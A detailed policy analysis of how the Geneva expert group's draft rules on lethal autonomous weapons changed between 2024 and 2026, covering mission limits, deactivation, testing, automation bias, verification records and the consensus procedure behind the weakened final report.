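The December draft said that a weapon should not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during operation. Small changes can add up. A drone that enlarged its search area by 5% every ten minutes would expand it from 25 km² to about 145 km² in six hours, though no single increase would look significant.

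A later version allowed a change if a human carried it out or authorised it. This was weaker than the assurance Human Rights Watch described, because "authorised" might include a general permission given before launch. China worried instead that the clause would rule out reliable authorisation. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. It argued that lawful updates could take place within limits people had set in advance, without anyone intervening at the time.

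Israel's observation is reasonable, but its wording would add nothing to existing law. A better clause would let the weapon freely change its route, height or speed, but not the recorded limits on area, end time, target types or number of attacks.

### Switching the weapon off

The December draft asked states to ensure that weapons could be deactivated in time "and/or" destroy or disable themselves. Under that wording, a manufacturer could fit a timer instead of a radio link for deactivating the weapon, even where the link would work. A timer that destroys a drone after six hours prevents later accidents, but it doesn't protect an ambulance that arrives in the second hour. The ICRC would require that users be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible, and reserves self-destruction or self-neutralisation for cases where they cannot. China's alternative, that developers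 include "appropriate" capabilities "as needed", would leave the decision entirely to the developer.

The ICRC also rejects the argument that a weapon's speed excuses its user from taking precautions. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets someone intervene, the law may require it to choose that one. This matters for a drone attacking trucks that a piloted aircraft could have attacked. It matters less for a ship's gun defending against a missile, because a slower weapon would probably fail to stop the missile.

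### Who is in command

The drafts called for a "responsible chain of command and control". China objected that "responsible" is subjective and that states organise these matters internally. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) stressed that such a chain must always consist of humans. Neither "responsible" nor "human" identifies whom an investigator should question after an attack. China is right that "responsible" adds little, and a treaty could replace it with a duty to record the name and rank of the officer who set the weapon's limits.

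### Testing in realistic conditions

The 0.5% error rate in the example is only as reliable as the tests behind it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would have to show the drone about 600 civilian vehicles without it making a mistake. Testing it on 600 clean cars on a dry airfield would satisfy a duty to "conduct testing", but would reveal little about how well it recognizes muddy tractors at dusk.

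According to the United Nations transcript, delegates disagreed about what conditions the tests should reflect. Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the text. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute, feared that removing "variable" would let states test in only a narrow range of settings, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments. Britain thought simulations should be required only when necessary, since states might establish performance in other ways.

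Britain's point is fair, because a live trial can be better than a simulation. The choice of method matters less than tying later use to the test results. A treaty could prohibit a launch in any terrain, season or weather for which the state has no recorded results. Even then, testers could not anticipate every way an enemy might make a bus look like a launcher.

### Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable

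A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is explainable if people can find out why it chose a target. Britain told the meeting that engineers generally call a system "traceable" if its history, data and decision logic can be reconstructed. This is different from tracing an attack to the officer responsible, which the word might suggest. Britain also said that the terms have no distinct legal meaning.

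France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", because no complex weapon is perfectly predictable. Either word leaves open who decides what is adequate. An earlier draft, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), at least required the weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to those responsible for using it. Unless the text specifies those people, a state could argue that its engineers understood the weapon even if the officer who launched it did not.

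The ICRC gives a more usable test. Users must understand what the sensors measure, what the weapon counts as a target and how it might fail, and must be able to predict its effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. The ICRC thinks weapons that keep learning after launch, and some swarms, are likely to fail this test. Utrecht University likewise preferred spreading specific requirements through the text over putting four labels in one paragraph. Specific requirements would help a tribunal, which could ask an officer what the sensors measured but would struggle to decide whether a weapon was "explainable".

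The tighter clauses below are invented, and their figures are arbitrary.

| Measure | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Restrict use to military objects | Attack only listed types of object that are military by nature |
| Area and time | Limit as appropriate | No more than 25 km² and one hour before a new assessment |
| Number of attacks | Limit the scale of operation | One attack per authorisation, counted across all weapons in the operation |
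| Mission changes | No significant change without human intervention | The weapon cannot change its area, end time, target types or number of attacks |
| Deactivation | Include appropriate capabilities as needed | An abort signal takes effect within five seconds, until the final approach |
| Command | A responsible chain of command | A named officer sets and records the limits |
| Testing | Conduct testing and evaluation | No launch in conditions for which the state has no recorded test results |
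| Understanding | Adequately explainable | The officer has passed an examination on the sensors, target profile and known failures |

### Duties or a list of tools

Several states did not want any of these measures to be compulsory. Finland understood the draft's list as examples of possible measures, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel called them practical tools and said South Korea and the United States shared its understanding. It proposed introducing them with "can include, where appropriate". China wanted to keep the reference to target types but remove those to scale, duration and area, arguing that different battles call for different ways of protecting civilians.

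Other delegations thought this would leave the text without substance. Bangladesh said that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options, and Pakistan did not want states to be able to choose the measures that suited them. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum and that all of them were needed, even if the details varied. Norway liked the chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may have been clever diplomacy, but a commander reading a treaty has to know whether the measures are mandatory.

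Flexibility is most justified for the size of the limits. A gun defending a ship in open sea can safely fire more often than a drone above a town. But the officer in charge of either weapon can set an area, an end time, a list of target types and a maximum number of attacks. A treaty could require all officers to set and record these limits, and impose fixed ceilings only in populated areas. Requiring that weapons can be deactivated is harder, because some underwater weapons cannot receive a signal and would need a specific exception.

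This compromise would not satisfy Israel, which argued that the text should focus on the legal outcome and not on how people reach their decisions. But the rules on precautions already regulate part of that process. An attacker who skips the required checks breaks the law even if the strike happens to hit a lawful target such as a tank. A duty to set limits before launch would add another precaution of the same kind.

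### When a person only approves

A fresh assessment before each flight protects nobody if the officer approves every recommendation on the screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. In the December draft, states were asked to prevent it "as much as possible".

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not trained soldiers and had little other information, so the result does not show how often a military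 crew would defer to a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds in armies, a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more without improving their judgement of when to rely on it.

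Overreliance on automation is much older than modern AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated monitor and some without. Students with the monitor noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it.

The best-known allegation from a war is that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds reviewing each target proposed by the Lavender system. It comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, which reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they mainly checked that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

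The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military's rules require analysts to check every target independently. This may be compatible with the officers' account, because they described what happened in practice.

Lavender is a decision-support system, which the ICRC does not count as an autonomous weapon. An army could use the same distinction to evade a treaty, by adding a "confirm" button to its drone and giving an officer 20 seconds to press it. Drafters could prevent this by counting an approval as human control only if the officer has information from a source other than the weapon, and enough time to reject the target. They could also require states to record how often officers reject targets. A very high approval rate would give an investigator a reason to look further, though it would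 not prove carelessness, since the software might be excellent. Armies could then test the officers with false targets in exercises, as airport security services do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

### Checking whether a state complied

Outsiders who examine the site of a strike still need a trustworthy record of the limits the commander set. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed tamper-evident records of each engagement, which a state could use to prove that a person had been in control.

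States can make such records checkable with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The state keeps the record secret but promptly deposits the code with a treaty organisation. If another state later challenges an attack, inspectors ask for the record and recalculate the code, which will not match the deposited one if anyone has changed the record since the deposit.

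Suppose the drone destroys a bus at 14:20. If the record gives an end time of 14:00, the state has broken its own limit. If the state cannot produce a record that matches the code, it has broken the duty to keep one.

The code shows only that nobody has altered the record since the deposit. An officer could enter a search area of 25 km² in the record and load 100 km² into the drone. A strike would expose this only if it fell outside the smaller area. The state might also claim that a pilot had chosen the bus and that the drone was not operating autonomously. The duty to keep records would therefore have to cover remotely piloted weapons too, so that the state had to produce the pilot's record. The army would need to store the record on the ground before launching munitions that explode on impact.

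In September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute suggested a more modest sentence, according to the United Nations transcript. Under it, states "should" keep records, such as operational logs, that are good enough for them to review how their own weapons functioned. This would help a government that wanted to investigate itself honestly, but it would not be verification, because outsiders would have no right to see the logs.

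Secrecy would be a serious objection to anything stronger. An enemy could learn how to disguise its radars from a record that listed the radar signals a munition was looking for. Even when the December draft encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, it allowed for national security and commercial secrets. Hashes reduce the problem because nothing readable leaves the country until someone challenges a particular attack. The number of hashes could still reveal how often an army launches its weapons, but the army could deposit one hash a day to cover all that day's launches. A state at war might still refuse to show inspectors anything, and a treaty could do no more than make that refusal a breach.

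Software is harder to verify, because the army could change it the day after an inspection. A treaty could require each engagement record to include a hash of the software in use, which inspectors could compare with the hash of the version they had examined. But the army's equipment would supply that hash and could be made to report the wrong one. Secure chips might prevent this if the inspectors trusted whoever had made them.

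The drafts left such changes to each state's own reviewers, calling for a new review when a modification had a "significant" or "substantial" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain preferred "material", which weapons reviewers know better. With any of these words, the state that wrote the update would decide whether it needed a review. A stricter rule would require a review of every change to the targeting software, but armies that update their drones every few days to counter jamming would find that very burdensome.

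An officer's judgement is even harder to verify because it leaves no physical trace. The nearest substitute is a record of what the officer could see before renewing the search and how long they could see it.

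## How the Geneva text changed from 2024 to 2026, and which changes weakened it

The December 2025 draft barred states from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Before adopting their report nine months later, the experts dropped that paragraph and several requirements that a weapons reviewer could have applied. Other edits in those months corrected mistakes or clarified terms. None of the drafts binds any state, so the examples that apply the test for dilution assume that states had adopted the wording as a treaty.

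### The successive drafts

Before the March 2025 session, Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) noted that states had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument, but said the rolling text could still help them converge on the rules a treaty would need. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists that year's later versions, including several that revised only one part. In den Bosch went through the 2026 versions when he opened the last session, according to the United Nations transcript.

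| Version | Main points for comparison |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Describes the weapon as an "integrated combination" of parts |
| 12 May 2025 | Uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 18 December 2025 | Bars manufacture and transfer of unlawful systems; restricts use to "military objects" |
| 5 June 2026, reissued in the draft report of 7 July | No restriction to military objects; requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
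| 11 August 2026, the chair's suggestions | "Control and human judgement"; no mention of the number of engagements |
| 3 September 2026, revised draft report | No paragraph on manufacture and transfer; "material" replaces "substantial" |
| 4 September 2026, adopted report | No references to design and development, ethics, or the four terms on predictability |

Whether a change weakened the text can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Human Rights Watch counts the removal of "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" as a loss, which is correct when compared with the July draft. But the December text, as the GGE on LAWS published it, contained none of those four words. The chair added them in 2026, and they were later removed.

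Delegates also had little time to write better wording in the final session, and deleting a disputed sentence is much quicker than agreeing on a new one. In den Bosch told them they had the room for 30 hours, and his suggestions ran to 24 paragraphs, an average of 75 minutes for each.

| Old wording | New wording | Who asked | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States "shall refrain from manufacturing", stockpiling or transferring unlawful systems | Deleted | The chair, after objections to "shall" | "Shall" is treaty language; "should" could weaken existing duties | Dilution |
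| The rules "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" | No reference to design and development | Unclear | Unclear | Dilution, though the old wording was weak |
| "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted | Unclear | Unclear | Slight dilution |
| Control ensures compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" | "International law applicable in armed conflict" | The United States, with British and Canadian support | Matches the CCW's preamble | Narrower outside armed conflict |
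| States "should" conduct legal reviews | States "must", according to their own obligations | States outside Additional Protocol I | A shared text should not extend a treaty to non-parties | Stronger verb, fewer states |
| States ensure that a weapon's capabilities "are understood" | They ensure that these can be understood | The chair | Nobody can guarantee understanding | Dilution |
| States should ensure control "through, inter alia," listed measures | Measures "include inter alia" the listed ones | The chair; several states wanted more flexibility | Circumstances differ | Recommendation becomes a set of examples |
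| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Use and effects can be understood | Several delegations | The terms have no agreed legal meaning | Dilution |
| Use restricted to "military objects" | No such restriction | Unclear | Unclear | Dilution of a vague limit |
| Limits on "the number of engagements" | Limits on the scale of operation | The chair | The words were redundant | A breach is harder to prove |
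| "Significant" or "substantial" modifications | "Material" modifications | Britain | Weapons reviewers know the term | Clarification |

### Narrowing what the text covers

Suppose a company builds a swarm of drones that attacks anything warm, and its government lets it sell the swarm abroad. Under the December draft, that government would be in breach on delivery. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer has since been removed. The remaining prohibitions concern use, so the government breaches nothing in the text by allowing the sale, and responsibility begins when the buyer launches the swarm. Other law may still forbid the sale. For example, the Arms Trade Treaty bars an export if the government knows that the buyer would use the weapons to attack civilians, but it binds only its parties.

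According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said on 3 September that the deletion was made because some delegations would not accept "shall" in a document that was not a treaty, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. The second reason is sound. If a treaty forbids a government to export a weapon and a later text only advises against it, the government's lawyers could cite the later text to argue for a weaker obligation.

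But the chair could have tied the duty to each state's own obligations, as he had just done to solve a similar problem with legal reviews. The wording "States must, in accordance with their obligations, refrain from transferring" such weapons would have imposed no new duty, but it would have kept transfers in the text for later negotiators.

The paragraph had problems besides its verb. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine had asked whether it was meant to match the promise in treaties on weapons of mass destruction never to do something "under any circumstances". If so, Ukraine wanted the same words, and if not, it wanted states to discuss how far the new standard went. Australia accepted the paragraph on the basis that negotiators would later work out the exceptions for countermeasures. The December text already allowed states to keep a minimum number of banned weapons for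 training and for developing defences against them. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not insist on reversing it, and Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

It is harder to judge whether removing "design and development" weakened the text. Under the December wording, a ministry that ordered a drone without considering whether its users could limit the search area would have been in breach years before the first launch. Without that wording, a breach arises only when someone uses the drone or fails to review it. However, the old paragraph only required states to take the prohibitions "into account", and it applied that phrase to use as well, so a commander could have cited it to argue that a prohibition was merely something to consider. Peru, which supported the paragraph, said for the record that it must not dilute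 the mandatory provisions elsewhere.

Deleting "use" from that sentence and requiring states to design weapons that can meet the other rules would have removed the risk. In the 3 September draft, the chair tried to clarify the paragraph's scope. According to Human Rights Watch, the references to design and development were gone by the time the text was adopted.

The December text said only that states "should" ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when people assessed their legal obligations. An army could have complied by briefly considering ethics and changing nothing, so deleting the reference changes the outcome only for an army that never considers ethics. The deletion may matter more in later talks, because the case for banning weapons that target people is partly ethical. Supporters can still cite the CCW's preamble, which refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates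 of public conscience.

### International law or only humanitarian law

Human Rights Watch and the chair, In den Bosch, describe the legal standard in the adopted report differently. Human Rights Watch wrote that the text had narrowed from all international law to IHL alone. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said when he presented the report a week after its adoption that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict.

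The drafting record supports the chair. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel asked on 1 September for the text to refer only to IHL, because it feared that a broader phrase would bring in obligations from other legal regimes. Bangladesh wanted "international law, in particular IHL" and mentioned human rights law, criminal law, state responsibility and the law on the use of force. Britain backed an American formulation that it considered consistent with the CCW's preamble, and suggested "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". Two days later the chair said he had used the preamble's language in the paragraph on lawful use and changed the paragraph on control to match.

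His later description fits that account. Human Rights Watch may have treated the two phrases as equivalent, since many lawyers call IHL "the law of armed conflict". But a software-generated transcript is poor evidence of exact wording, so the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the better source for the text of the standard.

The difference would matter if an army used an autonomous gun to enforce a curfew in an occupied town. Human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and the International Court of Justice has held that it continues to apply during armed conflict. A critic of the gun can invoke human rights law under this clause if the standard is "international law applicable in armed conflict", but not if it is IHL alone. A government that denies that human rights law governs its troops abroad would contest that argument under either wording.

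The new phrase does exclude a police force that installs the same gun at a border in peacetime. The December paragraph on control could have covered that case because it referred to international law in general. The ICRC warns that if states develop autonomous weapons that target people, those weapons risk being used in law enforcement. Within the CCW the loss is small, because the convention applies only to armed conflict and a protocol to it would not normally apply to the police. The loss would be larger if states took the text to another forum.

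One paragraph seems to have become broader. In the December version, states could use the weapons only "in accordance with IHL", and the paragraph mentioned no other law. If the adopted report kept the preamble's phrase there, the paragraph now covers more than IHL.

### Adding qualifiers

The change to the paragraph on legal reviews strengthened the verb but reduced the number of states it affects. Under the December text, every state "should" review new weapons. On 3 September In den Bosch amended the paragraph because states have different obligations, and the next day Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs that use "must". A state outside Additional Protocol I that fields a drone without a review would be ignoring the December recommendation, but on Türkiye's reading it would not be acting contrary to the new paragraph.

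The edit improved the text for parties to the protocol. They already have a treaty duty to review weapons, and the word "should" made that duty look optional. States outside the protocol also had a fair objection to acquiring, through a consensus report, an obligation from a treaty they chose not to join.

Ukraine replied that membership is a poor guide to practice, since some states outside the protocol review weapons effectively and some parties have no procedure for it. It considered review an emerging standard that the text could help develop. This is a good argument for recommending reviews to all states, but it doesn't show that all states already have a duty to conduct them. The drafters could have used "must" for states that have the obligation and "should" for the rest. Peru also objected to the words "as appropriate" in the introduction to that paragraph, because readers might take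 them as permission to skip reviews that the law already requires.

The paragraphs on misconduct were revised in a similar way. The December text required "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that might involve violations. The chair said his September version kept only the essence of this, without dictating to states how to run their internal affairs. Ukraine had argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations is customary law, so not purely an internal matter. Whether the revision weakened the text depends on which words the chair removed. If "reporting" was one of them, an army could investigate a strike on a bus without reporting its findings.

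A smaller edit weakened the text more. Under the December draft, states would have had to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood" through testing, guidance and training. In September, the chair changed this to ensuring only that the weapon *can* be understood, because nobody can guarantee understanding. If an officer launches a munition without ever opening its manual, the state has failed under the December wording because the officer does not know what the sensors measure. Under the September wording, the state can cite the manual as evidence that the weapon can be understood.

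A government can examine its officers and keep the results, even though, as the chair rightly said, it cannot directly observe what they understand. Requiring this in the text would have addressed his concern without letting an unread manual count as compliance.

Peru supports strong rules but proposed a weaker qualifier on bias. The draft asked states to prevent bias in data "as much as possible", and Peru preferred "to the extent feasible". "Feasible" has the advantage of being defined in existing CCW protocols as what is practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". But an army that skipped a bias test because an offensive was about to start would have trouble showing that it had done as much as possible, and could more easily argue that the test was not feasible. Ukraine wanted "must" in the paragraphs on bias because it regards reducing bias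 as part of the precautions the law already requires in an attack.

### Turning a duty into an example

The opening words of a list, called the chapeau, can change the status of every item below them. Under the December chapeau, states "should ensure" control "through, inter alia, the following measures". *Inter alia* means "among other things", so the most natural reading is that states should take all the listed measures and may need to take others.

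According to Bangladesh's account of the text, by 1 September it described the measures as ones that "include inter alia" those on the list. A state that fitted its drones with an off switch but set no limit on where they could search would not have followed the December recommendation. Under the August wording, even with every item on the list unchanged, that state could reply that the list describes the kinds of measure available and that it had chosen one.

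A drafter can see the effect by keeping one item and changing only the opening. The three versions here are invented:

| Chapeau | A state that sets no area limit |
|---|---|
| States shall take all of the following measures: | Breaches the treaty |
| States shall ensure control through measures that include: | May have breached it, if no other measure does the same work |
| Measures can include, where appropriate: | Breaches nothing |

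Canada wanted flexibility, arguing that people must first judge how much control an attack requires and then choose measures to match. That argument is stronger for an off switch than for limits on area and time, which a commander can set for any weapon. Because one chapeau applied to the whole list, delegates had to agree on the same wording for both kinds of measure. Separating compulsory measures from optional ones would have let them agree on the easier ones.

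The chair described the adopted version only as containing "relevant measures" for control and human judgement. On the final day, Türkiye gave examples of paragraphs that used "must", and the paragraph with these measures was not among them. Türkiye made clear that its list was incomplete, so this is weak evidence that the chapeau still did not impose a duty.

### Deleting what someone could check

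In August 2026 the ICRC asked delegates to restore a restriction to military objectives by nature, citing the May and December 2025 drafts as precedents. But the December draft had only the looser phrase "military objects", so deleting that phrase removed less protection than the ICRC's request would have added.

Removing the restriction to "military objects" still weakened the text. The restriction would have required a state that set its drones to attack every bus to explain why each bus was military. Without it, critics had to rely on the general rules about distinction and precautions. The restriction was already missing from the draft of 5 June, nearly three months before the final week and earlier than most of the cuts that campaigners complained about.

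The chair's August suggestions later dropped the reference to the number of engagements. United Nations transcripts show that Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Like Norway, the ICRC thought it gave more concrete guidance than "scale of operation" alone. An inspector can compare a count of strikes with a recorded maximum, whereas "scale" has no unit. Human Rights Watch's list of what the adopted report lost doesn't mention this reference, but it also leaves out the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, so the list doesn't show that the reference was restored. A drafter who wants to rely on it would need to check the measures in the final report.

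The four terms on predictability stayed in the text until the final two days. In den Bosch kept them in his 3 September draft, although some delegations objected that they were not agreed terms of IHL and had no shared meaning. He tried to answer the objection by adding an explanation of what each term required. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted version had none of them. The chair's later summary refers instead to a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

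Of the four terms, explainability and traceability mattered more than predictability and reliability. If a weapon is unpredictable or unreliable, its user will struggle to anticipate its effects, and the draft separately prohibited using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. That prohibition partly covers those two terms, so long as the adopted report retains it. Explainability and traceability have no such substitute. For example, a drone might pick the right vehicle 99 times out of 100, but its engineers might be unable to reconstruct why it picked the wrong one. That would have counted against the drone under the July draft. Under the new wording, the state could say that its officers understood the weapon's use and likely effects from the test results.

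Britain objected to "traceable" because engineers and lawyers understand it differently, which was a reason to define the word. Britain instead proposed referring only to explainability, and this would have kept most of the substance. Ukraine thought the retained criteria were common sense, because any responsible user wants a weapon that behaves reliably. The deletion avoided the argument about meaning, but it also removed the requirement that a state be able to reconstruct a mistake for investigators.

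### Türkiye's statement

A state can also weaken a text without changing a word of it. On the last afternoon, before the group had adopted anything, Türkiye took the floor to explain how it read the elements. It had meant to speak after the adoption, but the timetable made that impossible, according to the United Nations transcript. Besides its reading of "must", it placed several other understandings on record:

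- The elements create no legal obligations and do not expand existing ones.
- Joining the consensus does not mean accepting that the paragraphs reflect customary law, which would bind a state whatever treaties it has signed.
- The limit on changes to a weapon's mission does not prevent autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorised earlier, including for navigation and self-protection.
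- Nothing in the report affects legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or requires states to share source code or training data.
- The group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

The understanding about customary law may matter most in the long run. Customary rules bind all states because governments follow them and accept them as law. A lawyer could have cited a consensus report that used "must" throughout as evidence that the duty to review weapons had become such a rule. Türkiye said its acceptance meant it was willing to treat the text as a technical reference. That makes the report weaker evidence against Türkiye, and other states outside Additional Protocol I can copy the approach.

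The understanding about missions could affect an attack in which an army sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers, an air-defence radar locks on to it, and the drone attacks the radar, killing the crew. If only a person may change the drone's mission, someone has to approve a new type of target. On Türkiye's reading, the army could answer that an officer had authorised self-protection before launch. Navigation is a much easier case, since nobody needs to approve a drone's detour around a hill. The statement treated the two alike, although self-protection may involve killing people and navigation usually does not.

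Türkiye had good reason to make its statement. It is outside Additional Protocol I, and if it had stayed silent, other states might later have claimed that it accepted the broader reading. It also said openly that qualifiers in the report's recommendations were essential to its support, so nobody could claim to have been misled. Under the test for dilution, the statement leaves the text unchanged for the other parties, but it lets Türkiye defend conduct that the plain words seem to exclude.

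The chair agreed to put the statement on the record and asked whether anyone else wished to speak. Nobody did, and the public record of that session contains no reply to Türkiye from any state that reads "must" differently. States may have stayed silent without agreeing, particularly on the last evening of a three-year mandate.

### Changes that clarified or widened the text

The September draft replaced "substantial" with Britain's preferred word, "material", throughout, which probably helped. Belgium, Mexico and others had been uneasy about "substantial", and Mozambique expected "material" to make the text clearer. Suppose engineers change one number in a drone's software so that it attacks at 70% confidence in a target instead of 90%. The army could call this one-line change insubstantial, but would find it harder to call it immaterial, because it affects which vehicles the drone attacks.

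The American proposals that Britain supported included another useful correction. The December text prohibited making civilians the object of an attack "by LAWS", and the United States preferred "by means of" LAWS. The change doesn't affect which attacks are lawful, but it makes clear that people carry out the attack and the machine is their instrument. This is consistent with other paragraphs of the text, under which responsibility cannot pass to machines.

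On 3 September the chair also removed a statement that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". His reason was that some rules concern only particular weapons, so not all rules can apply equally to every technology. In the December draft, those words ended a sentence affirming that IHL governs the use of all weapons, past, present and future. As long as the rest of that sentence remains, this edit seems unlikely to exempt any weapon from the law.

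One late change may have made the text cover more than its drafters intended. The definition had referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the adopted version refers to components "operating together". Sari argues on EJIL: Talk! that the old phrase covered only parts a weapon needs in order to work. It would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new phrase, the station might be covered, and states might then have to put it through a legal review. In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing. If Sari is right, the edit strengthened the text, though campaigners had not asked for it.

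### Who weakened the text, and how badly

Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria did not name the delegations.

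The public record supports the complaint about timing better than it supports blaming particular states. The four terms on predictability were still in the text on Thursday morning but were not in the version the group adopted. Much of the bargaining in between was private. Delegates discussed the human role informally on Thursday evening, and UNODA lists no formal session for Friday morning. In the public sessions, Israel, Canada and Singapore also asked for looser wording, and the chair presented the deletion of wording on manufacture and transfer as his own decision.

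Other delegations had warned against such a late cut. On Thursday Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for moving forward and said further dilution would put the whole package at risk. Brazil called further dilution untenable. Neither blocked the report after the four terms were removed. Their warnings had little force once the alternative was to end three years of work with no text, which gave more bargaining power to any state willing to accept that outcome.

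In den Bosch, by contrast, told the preparatory meeting that although no delegation had got the outcome it preferred, this was not a loss because the work would continue. He considered the group's consensus on each paragraph an achievement. Austria partly agreed, calling the common understanding "no minor feat" and a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch also found it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

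These judgements are compatible. The report is a useful list of topics for negotiators, and it still covers most of the subjects that mattered in December. But it is clearly weaker as draft law than the July version, mainly because it has lost the ban on transfers and the requirement that people be able to explain and reconstruct what a weapon did. The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". That wording lets any state reopen the paragraphs that survived, and it also lets Austria or Brazil propose the missing ones again.

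## Protecting precise wording through forum, mandate and procedure

Austria and Brazil got their next chance in November 2026, when the CCW's parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. The main dispute that week was over the expert group's next mandate. A mandate affects how exact the rules on weapons can become, because it determines whether states are drafting law and who can veto a phrase.

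### How consensus and late nights favour deletion

Suppose 120 of the CCW's 128 parties would accept a one-hour limit on how long a munition may search, seven would accept no limit shorter than twelve hours, and one wants no limit. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the one-hour limit would pass with 34 votes to spare. Under consensus, the one state that wants no limit can block any limit without persuading anyone or suggesting an alternative.

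Supporters of a strict text also have a veto, and they used it against the weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. The veto is harder to use when failure would hurt them more than it would hurt their opponents. If the talks had collapsed in November, existing law would have stayed in place, which suited some governments, but the treaty's supporters would have lost the expert group, whose mandate had run out. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat quoted by Politico and cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

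Late bargaining also favours deletion. A delegate who receives a new sentence may need instructions from home before accepting it, and a sentence that satisfies one government may upset another. Deleting the disputed sentence requires no drafting, and every delegate can report that nothing in the text contradicts national policy. According to the United Nations transcript, in September the chair e-mailed the revised expert report on the same morning that delegates were to read it, when ministries in Latin America would still have been closed.

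A chair can make deleting text less convenient. The chair can circulate drafts two days before they are discussed and require a delegation that wants a sentence removed to offer a replacement. The chair can also keep disputed wording in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed, so that a deletion is at least visible. In the CCW, though, a state can object to these working rules too.

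Russia has used procedure in this way for several years. In a November 2025 paper published by the United Nations (2025), Australia and 49 other states protested against attempts to exclude observers. That year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The day before the 2026 conference opened, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers speaking. Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties worked informally for the rest of the week, without the European Union or other observers in the room.

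Informal sessions kept the talks going, but they make precise wording harder to protect because they leave no transcript for lawyers to cite. The chair explained the definition of an autonomous weapon in a formal session in September, so his explanation is on the record. But a lawyer who wants to know why a phrase was dropped from the November mandate has to rely on what delegates told journalists and campaigners.

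### What governments wanted in November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the parties to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. A wider group of 50 states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Italy, had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

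France and Germany asked for less once the conference began. Stanciuc reports that France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. France had signalled this in September, when it said the new mandate could be for negotiations but that finding a mandate everybody could accept would help.

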